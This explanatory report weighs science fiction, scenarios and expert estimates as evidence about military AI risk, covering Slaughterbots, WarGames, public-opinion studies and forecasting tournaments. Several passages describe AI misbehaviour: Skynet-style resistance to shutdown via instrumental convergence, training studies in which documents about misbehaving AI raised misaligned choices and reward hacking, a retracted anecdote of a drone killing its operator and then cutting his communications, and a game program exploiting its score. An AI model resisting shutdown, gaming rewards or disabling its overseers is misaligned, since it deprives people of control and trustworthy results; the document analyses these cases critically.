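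Scharre thought this scenario depended on four assumptions, quoted in Mind Matters (2018): governments would mass-produce the drones as weapons of mass destruction, they would fail to keep them from terrorists, there would be no effective defence, and the terrorists would be capable of large coordinated attacks. He called these assumptions "questionable, at best". If each assumption had a 50 per cent chance of holding if the earlier ones held, the chance of all four holding would be about 6 per cent.

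Russell has defended the film by telling Breaking Defense (2019) that colleagues who work on drones could build a weapon like the one it shows as a class project. But Scharre had already accepted that the technology exists, so this doesn't answer most of his objections. Scharre argued in IEEE Spectrum that terrorists in developed countries can't easily get military weapons of this kind, which is why they use cars, guns and homemade bombs.

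However, terrorists who could build the drones from commercial parts wouldn't need governments to mass-produce them or let terrorists get hold of them. Without those two assumptions, and with an even chance for each of the two that remain, the probability of the scenario rises from 6 to 25 per cent. So breaking a story into steps can also make it look too unlikely, if some of the steps are unnecessary. Scharre acknowledged that smaller attacks were already happening, and *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (Scharre, 2018) noted that several armed groups had recently launched mass drone attacks.

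Even if the film were accurate, it would be little evidence about losing control of a war, because its drones do what the people who launch them want.

### Many unlikely paths

Rejecting one story doesn't show that the total risk is low. Suppose autonomous weapons could start a war in ten independent ways, such as through a false radar track or a hacked boat, and each has a 2 per cent chance of doing so. The chance that at least one leads to war is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 per cent. If one of the ten, perhaps the one that resembles a film, were proved impossible, the total would fall only to about 17 per cent.

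Tversky and Kahneman pointed out that when people think in scenarios, they tend to judge an outcome reached by one chain of likely steps, such as a plan succeeding, to be more likely than an equally probable outcome that could come about in many unlikely ways, such as a careful plan failing.

The ten paths may also share a cause. Suppose all of them require both navies to deploy weapons that return fire automatically, which has a 20 per cent chance, and each path then has a 10 per cent chance of occurring. Each path would still have a 2 per cent chance overall, but the chance of at least one occurring would be 13 per cent instead of 18. A single agreement not to deploy such weapons would eliminate all ten paths.

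This calculation is easy to abuse. A pessimist could list a hundred paths, give each a 2 per cent chance and get a total of 87 per cent. If the true chance of each of the ten paths is 0.1 per cent, the total is only about 1 per cent. Few people can reliably tell 2 per cent from 0.1 per cent for an event that has never happened, so the calculation is useful mainly as a warning against ruling out the whole risk because one version of it is silly.

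### Famous hits and forgotten misses

Admirers of science fiction often reply that its authors have been right before. *Why Science-Fiction Writers Are So Good at Predicting the Future* (The Marginalian, 2014) credits them with a "formidable track record", including Arthur C. Clarke's prediction of the iPad and Douglas Adams's of ebooks. It also counts Ray Bradbury's prediction that we would reach Mars, though it concedes that only robots have. Jules Verne gets credit for the submarine in *Twenty Thousand Leagues Under the Seas*, but a Confederate submarine sank a warship in 1864, several years before the novel appeared.

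We can learn very little about science fiction's accuracy from its correct predictions unless we also know how many predictions failed. Suppose, hypothetically, that writers published 5,000 stories about future wars, each with four inventions that we could check today. If 1 per cent of those inventions came true purely by luck, the stories would still contain 200 correct predictions.

An author who makes contradictory predictions is also bound to be right sometimes. Robert Heinlein wrote that we would probably still be looking for a cure for the common cold, but elsewhere he wrote that medicine would conquer colds, cancer and tooth decay.

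The same problem affects professional forecasters. Supporters of the American futurist Ray Kurzweil repeat his claim that 86 per cent of his predictions came true. When the writer Dan Luu checked a Wikipedia list cited in support of that claim, he put the figure at 7 per cent. Luu also found that poor forecasters often advertise a few successes, or near-successes, and seldom examine their mistakes.

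### Scoring Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* describes a more systematic attempt, which Arb Research made in 2022. Karnofsky had argued that advanced AI might make this the most important century in history, and he wanted to know whether long-range forecasts deserve any trust. He chose Isaac Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein because their fame came from entertaining readers and didn't depend on their forecasts coming true.

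Arb collected 475 files, about a third of the three authors' nonfiction, and extracted the predictions. Its scorers marked each one correct, incorrect or ambiguous, and rated its difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (no trend to base it on). The results cover predictions about events at least 30 years ahead. Most predictions had no clear date, so Arb generally gave them the average time span of the same author's dated predictions.

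| Correct predictions, leaving out ambiguous ones | Asimov | Clarke | Heinlein |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 23 of 52 (44%) | 129 of 277 (47%) | 19 of 60 (32%) |
| What technology could do | 11 of 15 (73%) | 85 of 167 (51%) | 14 of 34 (41%) |
| Technology's interaction with the economy or culture | 12 of 37 (32%) | 44 of 110 (40%) | 5 of 26 (19%) |
| Difficulty 4 or 5 | 10 of 21 (48%) | 14 of 24 (58%) | 1 of 17 (6%) |

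Karnofsky considers this record mediocre overall but fine, and Asimov's part of it impressive. In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that only uncrewed ships would have landed on Mars by 2014, but he wrongly expected ground vehicles to hover a foot or two above the road.

The three authors predicted technology more accurately than they predicted how economies and cultures would respond to it. The table's figures for the economy and culture are the total minus the technology predictions. Overall, 51 per cent of the technology predictions came true, compared with 35 per cent of the others. The lower figure is probably more relevant here, because whether a clash between armed boats grows into a war depends largely on how two governments respond.

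Both figures may be too generous. If we count ambiguous predictions as failures, the writers' overall success rate falls from 44 to 37 per cent. The scorers also knew the outcomes, which makes it hard to judge how difficult a prediction was when it was made. For example, Clarke correctly predicted in 1964 that satellites would let people contact friends anywhere on Earth. Arb later lowered its difficulty rating to 3, and Karnofsky disagreed.

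Luu is much more pessimistic. He gave scores between 3 and 10 per cent to the three well-known futurists whose predictions he could rate numerically. Deep knowledge of a field seemed to help, and the software engineer Steve Yegge was right about half the time, though Luu chose the more successful forecasters from memory. We can't average his results with Arb's, because Luu and Arb scored different people by different standards.

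We can't infer from this how often plots come true, because Arb took no predictions from fiction. A novelist who describes a war between robots hasn't claimed that one will happen. Clarke told the BBC in 1964 that surgeons in Edinburgh might one day operate on patients in New Zealand. According to the Big Issue, he added that he was "perfectly serious", perhaps because a novelist has to make clear when he is giving a forecast. Asimov said he had no gift for prophecy, and liked to recall that his story about why nobody would ever climb Everest came out seven months after Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay had climbed it.

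### Wells and the future of war

H. G. Wells probably has the best claim to have foreseen new weapons in fiction. His story *The Land Ironclads*, published in 1903, thirteen years before tanks first went into battle, describes armoured vehicles that cross trenches and defeat an old-fashioned army. In *The World Set Free* (1914), aircraft drop "atomic bombs" on cities. Wells had been reading the chemist Frederick Soddy on radioactivity, which explains much of his success.

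Wells was less accurate about the details and the politics. His ironclads were around a hundred feet long, and his atomic bombs kept exploding instead of going off once. In *The World Set Free*, the destruction persuades the survivors to set up a world government. His explicit forecasts were also uneven. In *Anticipations* (1901), he couldn't imagine submarines doing anything but suffocating their crews and sinking.

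In Arthur Conan Doyle's story *Danger!*, published in July 1914, a small country starves Britain into surrender by using eight submarines to sink merchant ships. The magazine asked naval officers for comment, and some thought that no civilised nation would do this. Within a year, German submarines were sinking merchant ships. A novelist can therefore see a possibility that professionals dismiss, but nobody in 1914 could have told from the story alone that it would prove more accurate than the many others about future wars.

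In *The Future of War* (2017), the British historian Lawrence Freedman examined about 150 years of such predictions by novelists, generals and scholars. He gives no overall success rate, but he found that writers kept imagining a surprise attack that settles a war at once, and thought too little about how the victim would recover and fight on. Skynet's attack fits this pattern. The idea of a flash war partly fits it, which is a good reason to ask what the two governments would do after the shooting stops.

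Freedman also stresses that many authors wanted to change policy. George Chesney, an army officer, wrote *The Battle of Dorking* (1871), about a successful German invasion of England, to argue for better defences. Germany never invaded, but it might be unfair to count the story as a failed forecast, because people can prevent what a warning predicts by acting on it.

### Whether *The Terminator* is evidence

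Many people who worry about AI dislike the comparison with *The Terminator*, but skluug thinks they are mistaken. Skynet doesn't hate anybody, so the common complaint that real AI wouldn't suddenly start to hate humanity doesn't count against the comparison. In the first film Skynet attacks because it sees people as a threat, and in the second because they try to switch it off. Both motives fit what researchers call instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would share some intermediate aims. Almost any goal gives a machine a reason to resist being switched off, since it can't do much to achieve that goal afterwards.

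AISafety.info, an educational website, accepts that the Terminator films illustrate resistance to shutdown. It also sees a parallel with the AI arms race, because competition makes Skynet's rise hard to avoid. This parallel seems weaker. The first film mentions an enemy on "the other side", but in the second, a boy asks why Skynet would attack Russia now that it and the United States are friends. A better parallel in the same scene is that bombers with computers from the company behind Skynet fly with a perfect record before the government funds the larger system. People tend to check a machine less carefully once it has been right many times.

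skluug goes further and argues that people write stories about AI turning on humanity because it might really happen. If writers chose plots for their plausibility, the popularity of this one would be some evidence for it. But writers are also fond of time travel, and *The Terminator* depends on it as much as on Skynet. Popularity therefore can't follow plausibility very closely.

Any good reasoning in the films about how a machine might behave deserves attention, but it would be just as good without the films. Supporting the claim that a military AI might resist shutdown would require evidence such as a laboratory test in which a similar system interfered with a stop command. A film can help someone understand why such a test matters, but it can't replace the result. AISafety.info reaches much the same conclusion and recommends treating such stories as illustrations rather than arguments.

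Sceptics should apply the same standard. Military AI isn't necessarily safe because time-travelling cyborgs are absurd, or because no machine started a war in August 1997 as one does in *Terminator 2*. Even if a sceptic is right that someone's fear of armed boats comes from a film, we would still have to look at the boats' settings to find out whether they would fire on each other.

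## How fiction affects public belief and defence policy

Even a story that is poor evidence about the future can influence it if voters and officials act on what they have seen. The Estonian defence institute ICDS (2018) quotes Paul Scharre wondering whether anyone would fear autonomous weapons if James Cameron hadn't made the *Terminator* films. Researchers can't test this directly, so they have looked for smaller effects that they can measure.

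### Killer robots in films and surveys

Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons often call them "killer robots", and their opponents accuse them of using films to frighten the public. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tested whether films influence opinion in a 2018 experiment, which they summarised for the website Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans what they thought of autonomous weapons and which Hollywood films and series they had seen from a list. Half the sample answered the film questions first, so that they would have films in mind when answering the questions about weapons. The researchers also tested whether the phrase "killer robots" made people more hostile to the weapons.

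Neither the phrase "killer robots" nor the order of the questions had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. Carpenter had also found in an earlier survey that support for a campaign against the weapons didn't depend on whether its name included the phrase. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons. Opposition was stronger among those who had answered the film questions first, but only for the keenest fans.

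Young and Carpenter could randomise the order of the questions but not how many films people had seen, and fans may differ from other people in many ways. The effect of question order among fans is therefore better evidence that films matter than a comparison between fans and other people, but it comes from a small group. If a tenth of the sample were keen fans, about 50 answered the film questions first and 50 later. The study would have a four in five chance of detecting a difference between these two halves only if it were about 28 percentage points or more. Even in the full sample, the difference would have to be about 9 points, so the study could have missed a modest effect on the general public.

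Answering a question about a film is also a much weaker experience than watching one. Most Americans already know *The Terminator*, so the phrase "killer robots" may add little to the image they have. When asked to explain their views, few people mentioned science fiction, and most gave moral or tactical reasons. That counts against the idea that films created the fear, though people don't always know where their fears come from.

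For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, about six military uses of AI. Fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular in every country. Support for military AI in general depended mostly on whether people thought AI was beneficial, and then on how willing they were to see their country use force. People who saw greater risks in AI supported its military use more, perhaps because they thought their country would need it against a rival. This doesn't fit well with a general fear of military AI learned from films. But the survey didn't ask about fiction, which might still have contributed to the dislike of full autonomy.

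In a February 2024 survey of 1,015 American adults, people who watched more science fiction were more supportive of developing ways to upload human minds to computers, even though some television stories make the idea frightening. In one, a man keeps uploaded people prisoner as his servants. Such stories may make the technology exciting, or people who already like such technologies may watch more science fiction. A single survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

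### What stories do to opinions

Disarmament campaigners hoped that *Oppenheimer*, the 2023 film about the physicist who led the development of the atomic bomb, would turn audiences against nuclear weapons. In September 2023, researchers surveyed 1,095 Italians, 214 of whom had seen the film, and compared the viewers with similar people who hadn't. Watching the film made no detectable difference to support for withdrawing American nuclear weapons from Italy, or to views on using nuclear weapons or letting more countries have them. Viewers may have become more supportive of arms control talks, but that result depended on the method of analysis.

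Studies of many other subjects have found that stories influence people, though usually not by much. Braddock and Dillard (2016), in *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives*, combined 40 results on attitudes, from 7,132 participants. The average correlation between exposure to a story and agreement with its message was 0.19. If half the people in a study had read the story, a correlation of that size would mean that the average reader agreed more strongly with its message than about 65 per cent of non-readers, compared with 50 per cent if the story had no effect.

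*The persuasive effects of narratives* (Ma and Nan, 2025) examined 30 systematic reviews and found that stories were persuasive overall. Comparisons of stories with statistics had mixed results, so a campaigner with good figures might be just as persuasive without a film.

In three experiments reported in *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018), dystopian fiction made participants more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence. Jones and Paris found no evidence for the common belief that such fiction reduces trust in politics. A survey only about robots could therefore miss an important effect of a film about them.

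### False facts that survive a warning

Stories can also change what people think they know. In experiments on this effect, participants read a story containing a few false statements, such as "St Petersburg is the capital of Russia", and later take a general-knowledge test. In *Learning errors from fiction*, Marsh and Fazio (2006) tried three ways of stopping readers from repeating the errors.

Researchers first warned students that the stories might contain errors, which didn't help. They then warned everyone and gave some of them stories in much simpler language, to leave them more attention for spotting mistakes. That didn't help either. Finally, they made readers check for errors after every sentence. This reduced the number of errors that readers repeated, but according to Dreyer (2013), readers still repeated 5 per cent of the errors they had noticed.

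These experiments concern incidental facts rather than plots. For example, a film might leave a viewer believing that software can reliably recognise a face from a moving drone. Readers repeat fewer errors about well-known facts than about obscure ones, and most people know far less about drones than about the capital of Russia. We can't tell from these experiments whether such beliefs would last for years or affect anyone's vote.

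The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018) makes much broader claims about the effects of stories. The Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, based the report on four workshops with more than 150 experts. The report warns that exaggerated fears could lead governments to regulate AI too heavily and distract people from existing problems such as biased software, while exaggerated hopes could end in disappointment. It also notes that British news outlets often illustrate articles about AI safety with the Terminator.

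Some participants thought that fear had occasionally been useful, and that images of mushroom clouds had helped persuade people in the nuclear industry to take safety seriously. These are informed opinions, and the Royal Society acknowledges that it didn't carry out a systematic review. It doesn't identify a law or research budget that would have been different without a particular film, so its claims about policy are plausible but untested.

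### *WarGames* and Reagan's directive

The film *WarGames* (1983) has a fairly well-documented link to a government decision, which the American journalist Fred Kaplan traces in *Dark Territory* (2016). In the film, some missile officers hesitate to launch during a drill, so the military replaces them with a computer. A teenager looking for video games dials into the computer and starts a simulated nuclear war, which the officers at headquarters mistake for a Soviet attack.

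President Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David in June 1983. A few days later he described the plot to a group of advisers and members of Congress, and asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether it could really happen. Vessey looked into it and reported that the problem was much worse than the president thought. In September 1984, Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145, which gave the National Security Agency (NSA) a leading role in protecting government computers.

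We can trace the influence from the president's question to the general's answer and then to the directive. But the warning predated the film. Willis Ware, a computer scientist at RAND, had written about the dangers of networked computers in 1967, and the screenwriters consulted him. The film brought his concern to the president after years of reports had failed to do so.

The directive might have come eventually without the film. The NSA already had a computer security centre, and in the summer of 1983 news came out that a group of young people from Milwaukee had broken into dozens of computer systems, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory. The film probably sped up the directive, though we can't tell by how much.

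A film can draw a leader's attention, but it doesn't determine which problem the leader will see in it. Reagan's directive dealt with outsiders breaking into computers, but not with the computer that replaces the missile officers, which is the part of the film closest to autonomous weapons.

There is weaker evidence for the influence of *The Day After*, a television film about a Soviet nuclear attack on Kansas. Reagan wrote in his diary that it had left him "greatly depressed", and some people say it changed the Cold War. The diary is good evidence of his mood, but he had other reasons to seek arms control, and we know of no chain of decisions like the one that followed *WarGames*.

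### Terminators at the Pentagon

American defence officials often mention science fiction when they talk about AI. Reynolds (2023) collected several examples in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, asked how the United States should respond "if our competitors go to Terminators" that decide faster than people, even if they decide badly. In 2016 General Paul Selva, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, spoke of a "Terminator conundrum" and asked how anyone would know what was in the mind of an armed machine.

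We know what these officials said, but not whether the films influenced their decisions. One rough check is whether their arguments hold up without the film references. Work's argument does, because a rival with faster weapons would still be a problem. Selva's question depends more on the film, since a drone that searches for propane tanks has no hidden intentions to discover. But engineers often can't explain why a neural network chose a particular target, so he may have been using the film to describe a real difficulty.

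Reynolds worries that such language makes people imagine a race in which "they" have Terminators and "we" don't, and that it draws attention away from software that already helps choose targets. That seems a reasonable concern, but he doesn't identify a programme that the Pentagon started or neglected because of a film.

The name "Star Wars" for Reagan's missile defence programme is even weaker evidence that fiction affects defence policy. Senator Edward Kennedy used it to ridicule the plan the day after Reagan announced it, so the film only gave a nickname to a decision already made. Critics also had objections unrelated to the film. David Parnas, a computer scientist, resigned from an advisory panel in 1985 because he thought nobody could make the software trustworthy enough.

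Science fiction can also make a real technology easier to dismiss. General John Shanahan told Congress that until people had a chance to use AI, "it's science fiction" to them. He wanted officials to see AI working so they would take it seriously.

### The dispute over *Slaughterbots*

Stuart Russell and three colleagues wrote in IEEE Spectrum in 2018 that they had tried for years to warn senior defence officials that autonomous weapons could become weapons of mass destruction. Some officials, they said, had dismissed the danger because their experts didn't expect "the Skynet thing" to happen. But people could use such weapons for mass killing without any machine turning on its makers. Russell and his colleagues concluded that academic argument wasn't enough and that a film might make the point better.

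In the short film *Slaughterbots*, unknown attackers kill lawmakers and college students with tiny explosive drones that can recognise faces. Common Dreams (2017) describes the students as human rights campaigners. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, produced the film, and campaigners showed it at the UN talks in Geneva in November 2017, according to The Drive's *Slaughterbots Short Film Warns of the Dangers of Weaponized Drones* (2017).

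Scharre's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (CNAS, 2017) says that the film had over two million views within about six weeks. Scharre thought it worked very well as propaganda but failed as an argument for a ban. He doubted that governments would mass-produce such drones and let terrorists get them, and he thought people would find defences. Armed forces were already working on ways to shoot down or jam small drones, and he suggested that even chicken wire would stop drones as tiny as those in the film.

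Russell and his colleagues replied that the main danger was scale. A few people can launch 10,000 drones at once if the drones choose their own targets, whereas an attacker would need 10,000 pilots if each drone had to be flown by a person. They also doubted that defences would keep up with large swarms.

Since then, events have supported parts of both arguments.

| Disputed point | Evidence since 2017 |
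| --- | --- |
| Small, cheap drones can hunt individual people | Confirmed in Ukraine, mostly with a human pilot for each drone |
| Governments will produce attack drones in huge numbers | Confirmed: Russia and Ukraine make millions of drones a year |
| Software will choose the victims | Partly confirmed, but the documented cases involve types of object rather than particular faces |
| There is no effective defence | Too pessimistic: nets and jamming stop many drones, though onboard guidance weakens jamming |
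| Terrorists will use autonomous swarms for mass killing | No publicly known case |

Scharre's suggestion of chicken wire was better than it may have sounded, since both armies in Ukraine now hang netting over roads. But he was too confident that governments wouldn't build small attack drones in such numbers. They have built them mainly to attack soldiers and vehicles, which isn't quite the use he doubted.

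The closest real parallel to the film may be in Kherson, a Ukrainian city near the front line. UN investigators concluded in 2025 that Russian drone operators had deliberately hunted civilians there. Each attack needed a person to fly the drone, and the operators could see their victims on a screen. Drones of this kind can therefore terrorise a city without any autonomy, but Russell's argument about scale remains largely untested.

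The campaigners released a sequel, *If Human*, in 2021. Its website claims the film shows that autonomous weapons "have arrived", but a film with actors can't show that. The best-known evidence at the time was the UN report on Libya, which did not say that a drone had killed anyone without supervision.

It is also unclear how many people *Slaughterbots* persuaded, since its two million views don't measure how many viewers changed their minds. About 20 governments had called for a ban before it came out. We would need evidence like Reagan's question to Vessey to connect the film to a government's decision.

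### Novels written for military planners

Some writers produce fiction for armed forces. The American authors P. W. Singer and August Cole call their approach "useful fiction". Their novel *Ghost Fleet* (2015) describes a future war between the United States and China in which hidden flaws in Chinese-made microchips disable American aircraft. Its several hundred endnotes refer readers to real technology and research.

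The French defence ministry ran a similar project, the Red Team, from 2019 to 2023. Science fiction writers and illustrators worked with scientists and officers to imagine threats between 2030 and 2060. In one early scenario, people displaced by climate change help to form a pirate nation at sea. The writers didn't have to think this was likely, because their job was to find threats that officers might overlook when planning for familiar enemies, as they tend to do.

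Writing a story requires the author to work out what happens next, which listing risks does not. A writer who followed the petty officer in the strait through the night might realise, once the stop order fails, that nobody has decided who may telephone the rival navy. An officer reading the story could notice that gap without believing the rest of it. A story is also easier to read than a long report, so senior officers may be more likely to finish it.

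Evidence that such fiction improves decisions is much harder to find. The invitations to brief officials and places on military reading lists that its supporters can cite show only that people paid attention to it. The Pentagon later named a programme for uncrewed ships Ghost Fleet Overlord, but even if the name came from the novel *Ghost Fleet*, the navy had other reasons to want uncrewed ships.

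There is also some evidence that imagining scenarios can make judgement worse. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock describes experiments in which experts considered several possible futures for Canada and Japan in detail. As they imagined more ways each future could come about, they raised their estimates of its probability until the total was well over 100 per cent. This matters less if planners use a story only to find gaps in a plan, but a ministry that must divide its budget between threats needs some idea of how likely each one is.

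Researchers could test useful fiction fairly easily by giving some planning teams a story and others a plain report with the same facts, then running a crisis that contains a problem mentioned in both. If 40 per cent of the teams with the report and 60 per cent of those with the story prepared for the problem, the experiment would need about 95 teams in each group to have a four in five chance of detecting the difference. The crisis should also include a problem that neither text mentions, to check whether the story makes officers prepare for one threat but forget another.

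### Replacing the Terminator

The Future of Life Institute has also tried to change which stories people associate with AI. Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* quotes its futures director, Emilia Javorsky, who recalls that in the early days every article about the institute's work on AI risk "had a Terminator in it". The institute has since run a contest for teams to imagine futures in which AI benefits people. In one entry, an AI system distributes goods fairly, and in another, AI programs advocate for peace. (This is the same institute that produced *Slaughterbots*, so it evidently thinks that frightening stories have their uses too.)

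It also supported a competition for television scripts about fair uses of AI. The winning entry is set in a town where AI serves everyone equally, until a murder disturbs the peace. The writer presumably needed a conflict, since a story about a perfect world tends to be dull, as the Royal Society's experts observed.

*Scary Robots*, a survey of public responses to eight common ideas about AI, found more excitement than concern about only two of them, AI that makes life easier and AI that extends life. A few new hopeful stories are unlikely to change these attitudes much if the usual effect of a story is as small as Braddock and Dillard found.

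Even if they succeeded, people wouldn't necessarily be better informed. A story about an AI that distributes goods fairly is no better as evidence than one about Skynet. The Royal Society describes how early promises about nuclear power, such as electricity "too cheap to meter", later damaged the technology's reputation. To understand military AI, people probably need more stories about dull failures, such as a targeting program relying on an old map, but neither contest seems designed to produce many.

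### Stories in training data

Fiction may also influence AI systems directly, because language models are trained on text that includes novels, film scripts and decades of arguments about *The Terminator*. If most of the text about AI in a model's training data describes machines that deceive or attack people, the model might learn to behave the same way. This resembles the suspicion that books on nuclear strategy make models escalate in simulated crises, except that here the texts are about AI.

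Tice and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns), and varied how much of the training text described AI behaving well or badly. They then measured how often the models, given written scenarios, chose a misaligned action, one that conflicts with what people want from an AI system. Adding documents about misbehaving AI made such choices more common, while adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced their rate from 45 to 9 per cent. The kind of later training that turns a model into an assistant weakened these effects but didn't remove them.

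Researchers at Anthropic found something similar in 2025, in *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. The researchers trained models on documents that described this behaviour as typical of the company's model, Claude, but did not demonstrate it. The models became more likely to behave in related ways, such as flattering users. Further training removed the most severe behaviour.

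In both experiments, the researchers added text they had generated themselves, not published science fiction. The results support the idea that descriptions of AI can change how a model behaves, but they don't show how much of a commercial model's behaviour comes from films and novels and how much from news articles or research papers on the dangers of AI. Researchers could test this by training otherwise identical models on equal amounts of each. Choosing an answer in a written scenario is also easier than carrying out a plan, and the models in *Alignment Pretraining* were much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

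A language model that advises the captain is more likely to be influenced by fiction than the software on the boats in the strait, which isn't trained on novels. Developers could remove stories about hostile AI from the model's training text, but they would have trouble separating these from serious warnings, and a model that had never read about AI failures might be worse at recognising one. *Alignment Pretraining* gives some reason to think developers could keep the warnings and add more examples of AI behaving well.

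## How to weigh stories, scenarios, expert estimates and data

In May 2023, an American colonel told a conference in London that an AI-controlled drone had killed its own operator in a simulation. Newspapers, broadcasters and trade magazines soon repeated the story, but in early June he explained that there had been no simulation.

### The drone that "killed" its operator

Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a story in which a drone's software was learning in simulation to destroy surface-to-air missile sites. It scored points for each site it destroyed, but a human operator made the final decision on each strike. When the operator refused a strike, the drone missed out on points, so it killed the operator. The trainers then deducted points for killing the operator, so the drone instead destroyed the communication tower that relayed the operator's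 orders.

Robinson and Bridgewater (2023), in *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*, retold this under the heading "AI – is Skynet here already?" and called it "one simulated test". They were writing for the Royal Aeronautical Society, which had organised the conference. On 1 June, The Guardian (2023) reported "a virtual test staged by the US military", and Defence Connect's *Skynet goes rogue* also presented the story as a test. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) describes a tweet, shared hundreds of times, that carried a screenshot of the society's page. Serbia's state broadcaster published the claim on 2 June, according to SeeCheck's *Did an American AI drone kill the operator?*

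The accounts seem to go back to the same few paragraphs on the society's website, so they rested on one man's remarks and two reporters' notes of them. Someone who saw the story in all these places might still have thought it well confirmed.

An email to Hamilton before publication, asking which test he meant and when it took place, would probably have stopped the story. Gizmodo reports that the tech site Motherboard did ask the society about it and learned that Hamilton "mis-spoke" and was describing a thought experiment from outside the military. The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator* first reported the test as real, because the site had asked the Air Force for details but published before it got an answer. For the BBC's *US Air Force denies AI drone attacked operator in test*, a reporter spent several hours talking to defence and AI experts, all of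 whom were very sceptical.

A careful reader could also have found a flaw in the story without calling anyone. If the drone needed a person's approval before each attack, it would have needed approval to kill the operator, and afterwards nobody could have approved the attacks that earned it points. The story works only if the drone could attack unless someone told it to stop, which would put the human on the loop rather than in it. The War Zone similarly asked why the designers would deduct points for attacking their own side instead of making such attacks impossible.

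Some doubt remains because Full Fact couldn't verify which simulations the Air Force had run, and the Air Force's press office may not know about every test. But after Hamilton withdrew his account, there was no evidence left that the event had happened.

Hamilton also said that the Air Force wouldn't need to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible. He has a point, because programs do exploit flaws in how people score them. In 2016, OpenAI described a program that was supposed to win a boat race in a video game but instead went round in circles hitting targets that gave points, and never finished. This is better evidence than Hamilton's story because it happened, although the program didn't attack its supervisors. It shows that a badly designed score can produce unwanted behaviour, but not how often a weapon with such a flaw would get through testing.

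### Ten per cent of what?

A future war has no witnesses to interview, so people ask experts how likely one is. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads work at Anthropic on making AI systems do what people intend, put the chance of human extinction within ten years at over 10 per cent. He was supporting a colleague, Jacob Coxon, whose resignation post had over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

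Hubinger's figure has little to do with armed boats. ZMINA's *Anthropic researcher puts risk of AI wiping out humanity at over 10%* (2026), citing the BBC, reports that he called the risk from existing models "low" and was worried about future systems that might improve themselves. Other well-known estimates measure different things. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's 10 to 20 per cent covers three decades, according to The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?*, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a 25 per cent chance that things go "really, really badly", which could mean many things. Axios adds that inside an AI company, 10 per cent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty.

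Surveys can be just as hard to interpret. Experts in a survey reported by the University of Queensland (2026) judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10 per cent likely to cause a catastrophe within five years if nobody acts to reduce them. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, but also financial losses above $100 billion, which a single bad hurricane can cause. If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10 per cent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85 per cent (1 − 0.9¹⁸). The risks overlap, so the combined chance would be lower, but it's unclear whether the experts would accept a figure anywhere near that.

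Yasir Atalan, a researcher at CSIS, objected in September 2026 that the 10 per cent extinction figure came without a mechanism. His objection still has force even though supporters can name some mechanisms, because a list of them doesn't explain why the answer is 10 per cent and not 1 or 30. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes two broad paths that experts worry about, and the other Axios article mentions engineered diseases and systems that evade shutdown.

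RAND researchers have tried to work out how AI could cause human extinction. In Scientific American (2025), they doubted that the usual forecasts of that risk, often between 0 and 10 per cent by 2100, were of much use to policymakers. They found that none of their extinction scenarios "could happen by accident", and that an AI would first need to have extinction as an objective. Two navies could start a war by accident without any such objective, so an estimate of extinction risk can't be used as an estimate of the risk of war.

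Defenders of such numbers reply that refusing to estimate a risk also implies a judgement about it. Suppose a navy could limit its boats' automatic fire for $10 million a year, and a war would cost $1 trillion. If the navy rejects the limit as not worth the money, it is acting as though the limit would reduce the yearly chance of war by less than 1 in 100,000. The reply is sound, but it doesn't justify a bare estimate of 10 per cent, because the navy only has to judge whether the reduction is above or below 1 in 100,000 and doesn't need to know the exact risk.

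An estimate is much stronger when it rests on a known mechanism. Before the first atomic test, in 1945, Enrico Fermi offered other scientists a bet on whether the blast would ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe had already calculated that this was almost certainly impossible, as The Economist's *What are the chances of an AI apocalypse?* recounts. Bethe could use what physicists knew about nuclear reactions, but there is no equation for predicting how a cabinet will respond when a cutter is sunk.

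### What forecasting panels have said

The most careful attempts to estimate these risks are forecasting tournaments. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran one with 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people who had been unusually accurate in earlier tournaments. Participants first made estimates alone, then spent months exchanging arguments in teams and revising their answers. In the tournament, "catastrophe" meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years.

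| Median estimate of the chance by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts on that risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.1% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.4% | 3% |
| Catastrophe caused by nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear weapons | 0.07% | 0.55% |

Months of argument did little to close the gap between the groups. In a separate study from 2024, the institute asked how likely it was that a nuclear catastrophe would kill more than 10 million people by 2045. The median estimate was 4.5 per cent among 110 experts and 1 per cent among 41 experienced forecasters. None of these figures is specific to wars that an autonomous weapon starts.

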